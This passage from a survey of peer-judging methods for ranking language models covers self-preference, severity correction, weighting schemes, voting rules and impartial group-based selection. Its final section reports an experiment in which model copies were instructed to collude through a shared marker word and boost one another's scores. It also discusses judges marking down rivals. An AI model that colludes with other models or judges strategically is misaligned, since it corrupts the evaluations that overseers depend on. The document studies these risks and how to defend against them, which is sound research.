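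The measured self-preference depended heavily on the choice of comparison. Comparing along a row of the matrix shows whether the Qwen judge prefers Qwen's answers to those of other families. By this measure Qwen seemed strongly biased and Yi not at all, but the results mostly tracked the quality of each family's answers, with a correlation of 0.95. Awuni and colleagues therefore compared down the columns, checking whether Qwen's answers did better with the Qwen judge than with the other three.

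| Family | Support from its own judge | Average support from the other judges |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% |
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% |
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% |

All four families scored higher with their own judge, by 3.4 to 8.4 points. Adjusting for human verdicts on a subset of the answers didn't reduce the effect. Familiarity may partly explain it, since text from a judge's own family was about twice as predictable to that judge, per word. Adjusting for predictability reduced the estimated family effect by 61%. However, Pombal and colleagues found that self-preference persisted even among the answers that were most predictable to the judges, so familiarity is unlikely to explain all of it.

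The order of the four families is Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Yi, whether or not their own judges count. Awuni and colleagues report that changing the make-up of the panel altered 18.5% of individual outcomes. But many of their judges' verdicts were already unstable, and 55.4% of them changed when the two answers swapped places. A change in one comparison on one prompt is also much less serious than a change in the overall ranking.

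Pombal and colleagues published how far each of their twelve judges' scores for each model on HealthBench differed from the reference score. These figures, with judge severity removed, are enough to recompute the ranking under different exclusion rules. Here are the averages for four of the models.

| Scores that count | GPT-5 | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen3 30B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All twelve judges | 67.4 | 57.0 | 56.7 | 50.1 |
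| All except the model itself | 66.7 | 57.2 | 56.7 | 49.3 |
| None from the same family | 66.4 | 56.3 | 56.7 | 48.9 |

Leaving out self-appraisals doesn't change the ranking of the twelve models. Leaving out appraisals between relatives as well only moves Qwen3 30B ahead of Gemma 3 12B. Those two are nearly tied anyway, and they swap mainly because Gemma 3 4B rated its larger relative 8.5 points too high. The example with copies of B shows the same pattern on a much larger scale.

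Relying on a single judge is far riskier. If Gemma 3 4B were the only judge, it would score 58.6 and GPT-5 would score 58.7, although the reference puts GPT-5 more than 23 points ahead. Most of that error comes from Gemma 3 4B underrating GPT-5, so barring it from judging its own answers would still leave GPT-5 behind both larger Gemma models.

Judges don't always favour models from their own family. In *Play Favorites*, the GPT and Claude judges inflated the scores of models from their own families, but the Llama and Mistral judges did not. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child safety, found no strong sign that its three judges were lenient towards their own families. The gap among OpenAI's models in League of LLMs mostly reflected better programs. An evaluator therefore can't assume that the presence or absence of this bias in one family carries over to another.

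### What exclusion costs

Excluding relatives stops a family from raising its own scores, but the family can still lower other models' scores. In the example with copies, B and C have mirror-image marks, but under the strictest rule B scores 0.638 and C scores 0.519. This is because C gets 0.4 from each of the three judges that count only accuracy, while B faces only one judge that counts only clarity. If the evaluator treats the three copies as one judge, B and C are level again at 0.638.

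Leaving out self-appraisals lets judge severity affect the ranking, and leaving out judgments between relatives can make this worse. Suppose five models judge one another, and three of them are relatives that all mark one point lower than the other two. Without self-appraisals, each relative has two harsh judges out of four and each outsider has three, so the relatives gain a quarter of a point on the outsiders. If judgments within the family are also left out, the relatives have no harsh judges and their advantage grows to three-quarters of a point, so a rule meant to stop favouritism helps the family it was meant to restrain. The evaluator therefore needs to correct for severity before excluding any judgments, for instance with a regression like the one Spiliopoulou and colleagues used.

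Excluding relatives can also remove the best judges. Chen and colleagues found that models which were better at a task were usually better at judging it too, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.90. If the strongest models on a panel come from one company, excluding relatives leaves their answers to weaker judges, which may miss what makes those answers better. Alternatively, the panel can keep every score and subtract the estimated self-bonus and family bonus, as Spiliopoulou and colleagues propose. This keeps the best judges but needs human ratings, or at least trusted outside scores, to estimate the bonuses.

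It isn't always clear which models count as relatives, either. Developers often train one model on another's output, and Pombal and colleagues cite evidence that judges can favour models trained on the judges' own output. A rule based on company names would miss such pairs. Comparing scores down each column can reveal them, because a model trained on one judge's output would score unusually high with that judge but not with the others.

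## Which ways of combining judgments make the ranking steadier?

The plain average counts every judge equally. On a large panel this dilutes one judge's unusual weights, and it needs no assumption about which judges are good. But it doesn't correct for a judge that is harsher than the others, uses more of the scale, guesses, or unfairly marks down its rivals. Researchers have proposed remedies for all of these problems, but most need an assumption that the plain average doesn't.

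### Correcting for severity

Suppose judge i gives model j the score

Sᵢⱼ = qⱼ + cᵢ

where qⱼ is the quality of model j and cᵢ is the judge's offset, which is negative for a harsh judge. If the evaluator drops self-appraisals, model j's average over the other n − 1 judges is

qⱼ + (C − cⱼ)/(n − 1)

where C is the sum of all the offsets. C is the same for every model, so only cⱼ can change the order. This term is the advantage that dropping self-appraisals gives a harsh judge. In a cohort of twelve, a judge that marks 1.1 points lower than the rest gains 0.1 points on each rival.

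The usual correction is to fit the offsets. A computer looks for the values of q and c that come closest to all the recorded scores, and the evaluator ranks the models by q. If every model scores every other model, this gives the same order as a much simpler sum:

average score received + (average score given)/(n − 1)

The harsh judge gives scores about 1.1 points lower than the others do, so the second term cancels the 0.1 points that judge gained. If judges score only some of the models, a judge may give low marks simply because it saw weak answers, so the shortcut no longer works and the evaluator needs the full regression. Neither the shortcut nor the regression helps with a judge that is harsh about only one criterion or one kind of answer.

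### The geometric mean and the 1-to-10 scale

Judges also differ in how widely they spread their marks. For cross-efficiency, Balk and colleagues argue for replacing the ordinary mean with the geometric mean, the nth root of the product of the n scores. They reason that each set of weights defines its own scale, on which ratios are meaningful but the unit is arbitrary. One warehouse can be twice as productive as another under a given set of weights, whatever the unit.

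The ordinary mean depends on those units. Suppose one set of weights gives P 0.8 and Q 0.5, and another gives P 0.3 and Q 0.5. P's mean is 0.55 and Q's is 0.50, so P leads. If the analyst doubles both scores under the second set, which leaves their ratio unchanged, Q leads by 0.75 to 0.70. The geometric mean puts Q ahead both times. Balk and colleagues cite a theorem about rules that treat all appraisers alike and return the common score when they agree. According to the theorem, the geometric mean is the only such rule that makes the ratio of two combined scores meaningful.

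Switching to the geometric mean also widens A's lead, because low scores now hurt more. For the original models A, B and C, it gives A 0.862 and each specialist 0.705. A model with no marks for accuracy would get 0 under B's weights and therefore 0 overall, however clear its answers were. An evaluator might welcome that, but it also lets any single judge reduce a model's overall score to 0. The hidden common weights disappear too, since Anderson and colleagues' proof depends on adding the scores.

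Ratings from 1 to 10 don't meet the condition behind the argument. In the rubric that Margalit and colleagues used, 7 to 9 means mostly correct and 4 to 6 means partly correct, so an 8 isn't twice as good as a 4. The starting point of the scale is also arbitrary. If two judges give P marks of 10 and 2 and Q marks of 6 and 3, the geometric mean favours P by 4.47 to 4.24. On a scale from 0 to 9, these marks become 9 and 1 for P and 5 and 2 for Q, and the geometric mean favours Q by 3.16 to 3.00. The ordinary mean puts P ahead on both scales.

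For ratings like these, it makes more sense to subtract each judge's average and, if spreads differ, divide by the judge's standard deviation. This did not change the ranking on the Agents-as-Peers questions with a complete set of scores. But a judge that barely tells good answers from bad ones gives nearly the same mark to everything, and dividing by its small standard deviation mostly amplifies random differences.

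### Giving more weight to judges that discriminate

It would be better to estimate how much information each judge provides. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, do this for pairwise comparisons. In their model, the probability that judge k prefers model i to model j is

σ(γₖ(sᵢ − sⱼ)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

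Here s is a model's quality and γₖ is judge k's discrimination, or how strongly its verdicts respond to differences in quality. A judge with γₖ close to zero picks winners almost at random. The fitting procedure needs no answer key. It chooses all the values of s and γ together to make the recorded verdicts as probable as possible. Setting every γ to 1 gives the standard Bradley–Terry model, which treats all judges alike.

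Estimates of γ ranged from 0.046, for a small DeepSeek model, to 3.511, for Kimi K2 Thinking Turbo, in a pool of six weaker and two stronger judges. When one of two answers comes from a model that is 0.5 points better, Kimi should pick that answer about 85% of the time and the DeepSeek model about 51%. Counting their votes equally would waste much of the information in Kimi's votes.

With this pool, weighting raised the Spearman correlation with a reference ranking from 0.832 to 0.921. The reference ranking came from applying the same weighted method to the full data, so the result shows that the method can recover its full-data ranking from fewer verdicts, but not whether that ranking is right.

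Human votes make a better test. On 20 models from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between pairs of anonymous answers, the correlation with the human ranking was 0.970 without weighting and 0.996 with it. Both correlations are high, but weighting still brought the ranking noticeably closer to the human one. The sum of squared differences in rank fell from about 40 to about 6, and three swaps between neighbours would be enough to produce a sum of 6.

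Weighting also moved GPT-4 from third place to first, which Xu and colleagues count in favour of weighting. But GPT-4 scored 0.728 and Claude-v1 scored 0.725, each with a margin of about 0.21 either way, so the data don't settle which is first. They also report that weighting narrowed the confidence intervals slightly, from an average of 0.278 to 0.264. However, weighting also brought the scores closer together, so the intervals grew from about 14% to about 20% of the gap between the best and worst models.

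A judge gets a high γ by agreeing with the ranking that the panel supports, and Xu and colleagues state that γ doesn't measure correctness. Their model also assumes that judges make independent errors, but Kohli's results suggest that this assumption often fails. If six of eight judges like a confident tone and the other two check facts, the fitted scores will reflect tone, and the two careful judges will look unreliable because they keep disagreeing with those scores.

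### Trust weighting

Another approach is to let the models decide which judges to trust. Chang, Piff and colleagues (2025), in *EigenBench*, use it to measure traits such as kindness, for which there is no answer key. Judges receive a list of criteria, called a constitution, and compare pairs of answers in both orders. From these verdicts, the method estimates Tᵢⱼ, the probability that judge i would choose model j's answer as the best in the cohort. Each judge's probabilities add up to 1, so it has one unit of trust to distribute. Model j's score is then

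tⱼ = t₁T₁ⱼ + t₂T₂ⱼ + … + tₙTₙⱼ

Each judge's influence is its own score. This has a definite solution, even though it looks circular. The computer starts by giving every judge equal influence, calculates the scores, uses them as the new influence, and repeats until they stop changing. PageRank uses the same idea when it gives more weight to links from important web pages.

The step before this one resembles cross-efficiency closely. To estimate trust, Chang and colleagues give each judge a list of numbers u, for how much attention it pays to several hidden aspects of the constitution, and each model a list v, for how it performs on them. The judge's opinion of the model depends on

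u₁ᵢv₁ⱼ + u₂ᵢv₂ⱼ + …

This has the same form as a cross-efficiency score with one input, where u replaces the weights and v replaces the outputs. But the computer has to infer both lists from the verdicts, and the hidden aspects have no names such as accuracy or clarity.

Chang and colleagues tested the method on GPQA, which has known answers that the judges didn't see. The method's ranking of 15 models had a Kendall's tau of 0.77 with the true ranking, so 12 of the 105 pairs were in the wrong order. That is a good result for peer judging, but it is little evidence of whether trust weighting helps. The most trusted model had only about 1.6 times the influence of the least trusted, so equal votes would probably have led to a similar ranking.

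They also compared the AI judges with seven people, some of whom wrote the paper. The AI judges agreed with people slightly better than people agreed with one another. A person's assessments of the models differed from an AI judge's by 0.313 on average, while two different people's differed by about 0.366. The paper reports 0.313 for both, but its average for people includes each person's distance from themselves, which is zero.

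The method assumes that a model that follows the constitution well is also good at judging how well models follow it. Chen and colleagues' results support a similar assumption in mathematics and programming, where models that did a task better were usually better at judging it. The assumption is less convincing for character, and Chang and colleagues themselves doubt that a plainspoken model is a better judge of plain speaking.

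If the assumption is wrong, trust weighting can amplify a majority's bias toward its own style. For example, five equally good models might judge one another, three with one style and two with another. Each judge gives a model of its own style three times as much trust as a model of the other style. With equal votes, each model in the majority scores 0.208 and each in the minority 0.188. Trust weighting gives more weight to judges with higher scores, which here are the majority, so the scores become 0.216 and 0.176 and the gap nearly doubles.

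An evaluator can limit this by reserving a share of the influence for human judges. Chang and colleagues describe a version in which that share stays fixed, however the models rate one another. This requires some human labels, but a small group of people may be enough to anchor the scores.

Trust weighting doesn't eliminate rank reversal either. Chang and colleagues started with four models and added two Claude models, first separately and then together. They kept the average of the original four fixed so the scores would be comparable.

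| Cohort | GPT 4.1 | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Original four models | 1482 | 1501 |
| With Claude 3.5 Haiku | 1484 | 1499 |
| With Claude 4 Sonnet | 1477 | 1486 |
| With both | 1487 | 1478 |

They call the scores relatively stable, and the changes are small. But GPT 4.1 overtakes Grok 4 once both new models are added, just as adding a unit in cross-efficiency can reverse the order of two others.

### Pulling judges towards the consensus

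*UDA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps every judge but corrects its verdicts. Each judge has its own table of Elo ratings for the models. In ordinary Elo, a fixed constant sets how far one result can move the ratings. In UDA, a small neural network sets that value for each comparison and also softens the verdict. The network takes as input numerical representations of the two answers and of the judge's own answer to the same question, so it can learn to discount a win when the winning answer resembles the judge's own.

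Without human labels to train on, the network learns to bring each judge's ratings closer to the average of all the judges' uncorrected ratings. In the experiments, ten models judged one another. On 100 new questions, the spread between judges fell by 63%, and their average correlation with human rankings rose from 0.65 to 0.81.

The training aimed for the first result, so it isn't independent evidence of quality. The second result is independent evidence, but only about single judges. An average of ten judges is usually more accurate than one of them, so pulling each judge towards the average should raise its agreement with people even if the average stays the same. The method is therefore most useful to somebody who will later rely on one judge, because a panel that averages its scores already has most of the benefit.

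The simplified theory that Zhang and colleagues offer has the same limit. It assumes that the correction replaces a judge's bias with

α × (its own bias) + (1 − α) × (the panel's average bias)

The judges' biases get closer together, and their total size can't increase. But the panel's average bias doesn't change, as we can see by averaging this expression over all the judges. If every judge overrates long answers, they will all still do so afterwards. Zhang and colleagues warn that the method might reinforce a bias that most judges share and make an unusually accurate judge slightly worse.

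### Combining rankings instead of scores

If judges rank the answers instead of scoring them, differences in severity and spread disappear, since a harsh judge still has to put one answer first. The evaluator then needs a way to combine the rankings. *LLMs Judge Themselves* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared several voting rules on six models from OpenAI and Anthropic. For every question, each model ranked all six anonymous answers, including its own.

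They recommend the Kemeny–Young rule. For each possible order of the models, a computer counts how often a judge ranked a pair the other way round, and the rule chooses the order with the fewest disagreements. A computer can easily check all 720 orders of six models, but twelve models have about 479 million, so a larger panel needs a more efficient search.

On a set of general questions, the Kemeny–Young ranking had an average Pearson correlation of 0.367 with the human ranking from Chatbot Arena. Averaging the ranks gave 0.300, no better than the best single judge's 0.313. By Kendall's tau, Kemeny–Young's advantage over averaging was smaller (0.362 against 0.322), and another voting rule did slightly better than both.

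These correlations are for single questions, and they varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 0.54. Some of that variation is unavoidable, because the human ranking is of models overall, and the best model overall won't write the best answer every time. The evidence favours Kemeny–Young over averaging ranks, but not by enough to make the choice of rule a priority. Instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first-place votes, did badly, with a correlation of −0.151. Six voters cast few first-place votes, but that should push the correlation towards zero, so the negative figure may be due to a problem in how the researchers applied the rule.

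Gao and colleagues also conclude that Kemeny–Young largely removes the effect of self-preference, because the ranking hardly changes when they leave out self-appraisals. This holds for most models. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku ranked itself 0.9 places higher than its peers did on the general questions, but including its self-appraisal raised its combined rank by only 0.04 places.

The mathematics questions are an exception. With self-appraisals included, the newest GPT-4o came first with an average rank of 2.25, ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 2.37. Without them, Claude came first with 2.33 against GPT-4o's 2.51. The order changed because GPT-4o had ranked itself higher than its peers ranked it, while Claude had ranked itself lower. A voting rule can't fully offset this difference when each model supplies one of only six votes, so it is still safer to leave self-appraisals out.

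### Cyclic preferences

Unlike scores, pairwise judgments can also form a cycle. A judge may prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, in which case no ranking can match all of its verdicts.

Even a careful judge can produce a cycle. Suppose a judge picks whichever answer is ahead on more criteria, as Pan and colleagues' judges did when they broke the rubric's rule. X scores 3, 2 and 1 for accuracy, clarity and detail, Y scores 2, 1 and 3, and Z scores 1, 3 and 2. X beats Y on accuracy and clarity, Y beats Z on accuracy and detail, and Z beats X on clarity and detail. A judge that applied fixed weights to these scores couldn't produce a cycle, because each answer would have a single total. Cross-efficiency avoids cycles for the same reason.

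In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) measured how often cycles occur when two judges each compare sets of three models on questions from AlpacaEval, a public benchmark. GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts formed cycles on about 4% of questions when the models clearly differed in ability, and on 8.5% when they were similar. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, the figure was 21% to 23% in every case. Both judges are old models, and their results suggest that better judges produce fewer cycles.

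The way a judge compares answers also affects how steady the ranking is. When Chang and colleagues had five small models write a separate reflection on each answer before comparing them, the rate of cycles fell from 5–15% to 3–6%.

Cycles are most damaging when a benchmark compares every model with one fixed opponent, as AlpacaEval does. GPT-4o ranked above an earlier GPT-4 Turbo when the opponent was Llama-3-70B, but below it when the opponent was Claude 3 Opus. The choice of opponent works like an arbitrary choice of weights, and is usually made for convenience. The reversal mattered little in this case because the two models won equally often against each other.

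The remedy is to compare every model with every other in a round robin, then use a Bradley–Terry fit to give each model one rating. If some models form a cycle, such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, the fit pulls their ratings closer together without favouring whichever one did best against a particular opponent. For 20 models, this method raised Kendall's tau with the human ranking from 0.821 to 0.863, which means about 4 more of the 190 pairs were in the right order.

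A round robin of 20 models needs 190 match-ups for each question, compared with 19 against a fixed opponent. The same study describes a way to add a new model with fewer match-ups. The new model first plays one in the middle of the table, then moves up or down depending on the result. This takes about log₂ M opponents for a table of M models, or about four or five for a table of 20, and the study found the ranking nearly as good.

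### What stops a judge from marking down its rivals?

All of these methods assume that judges mark honestly. Dropping self-appraisals stops a model from raising its own score, but it can still get ahead by giving its rivals low marks. In DEA, the aggressive goal deliberately lowers rivals' scores. The effect is limited because the analyst can change only the weights and must apply them to the real figures, whereas an AI judge can give a good answer any mark.

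On a panel of twelve without self-appraisals, a judge that gives its closest rival 1 instead of 8 lowers that rival's average by 7/11, or about 0.64 points. The severity correction restores only an eleventh of this loss, because it adjusts for judges that are harsh to everyone. Rankings limit the damage better because, under Kemeny–Young, each judge has one vote on the order of any two models, however far apart it scores them.

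Trust weighting does not protect against manipulation. *Strategyproof Peer Selection using Randomization, Partitioning, and Apportionment* (Aziz, Lev and colleagues, 2016) notes that participants can manipulate PageRank-type methods. It also criticises a US National Science Foundation pilot in which grant applicants reviewed one another's proposals. Reviewers earned bonus points for their own proposals by agreeing with the consensus, which rewarded them for guessing what others would say.

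Aziz and colleagues look for a procedure that is impartial, meaning that nobody's marks can affect whether they themselves are selected. The simplest approach, which they credit to Alon, Fischer, Procaccia and Tennenholtz (2011) among others, is to divide the candidates into groups. To choose three of twelve models, for example, the evaluator would:

1. put the models into three groups of four at random
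2. have each model judge only the models outside its own group
3. select the best-scoring model from each group.

A model judges only models in other groups, which aren't competing with it for a place. It therefore gains nothing by giving them falsely low scores.

The price is that good models may land in the same group. In this example, even perfect judges would select the true top three only 29% of the time, because all three have to be in different groups. (The second-best model avoids the best one's group with probability 8/11, and the third-best then lands in the remaining group with probability 4/10.)

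Aziz and colleagues reduce this problem by letting the judges decide how many places each group gets. Each judge divides exactly one point among the models it reviews outside its group, and a group's share of the places is its share of all the points. A judge still can't help its own group, because its point always goes to other groups. If a group's share comes to 1.5 places, a lottery decides whether it gets one or two. They prove that the lottery is necessary because no fixed rounding rule can always select the right number of models and remain impartial.

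In simulations modelled on the grant pilot, with 130 proposals and 30 places, the procedure selected about one more proposal from outside the top 30 on average than plain scoring by honest reviewers, and up to two more in the worst case. Giving each group a fixed number of places added roughly one more such proposal. The simulated reviewers all agreed on the true order apart from random errors, so the loss of accuracy could be greater when reviewers want different things. It would also be greater in a small cohort, where a single unlucky grouping affects a larger share of the places.

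Aziz and colleagues also suggest putting participants who might collude in the same group, where they can't score one another. An evaluator could group AI models by developer, which would also stop related models from judging one another. A fixed number of places for each group would put a company with several strong models at a disadvantage, so the judges should decide how many places each group gets. The guarantee covers only which models are selected, so it suits a shortlist or a prize. A full leaderboard also needs an order between models from different groups, which a model can still influence.

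This protection may be needed, since Chang and colleagues showed that models can collude when told to. They instructed copies of GPT-4.1 Mini to include the word "plebeian" in their answers and to prefer any answer that contained it. As they added up to five of these copies to a panel of three honest participants, the copies' scores rose quickly, but the honest participants' scores relative to one another hardly changed. The copies didn't always follow the instruction, and Chang and colleagues expect that a more forceful instruction would have let the copies dominate once they were in the majority.

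That experiment doesn't show whether models judge strategically when nobody asks them to. Margalit and colleagues treat their judges as evaluators following a prompt, and Gao and colleagues leave strategic behaviour to later work. Self-preference isn't evidence of strategy either, because a model may sincerely prefer its own style. A strategic judge would mark down its close rivals but have little reason to mark down weak ones. To test for this, researchers could have the same models mark the same answers twice, once as contestants and once as outsiders, and check whether they give close rivals lower marks when they are contestants.
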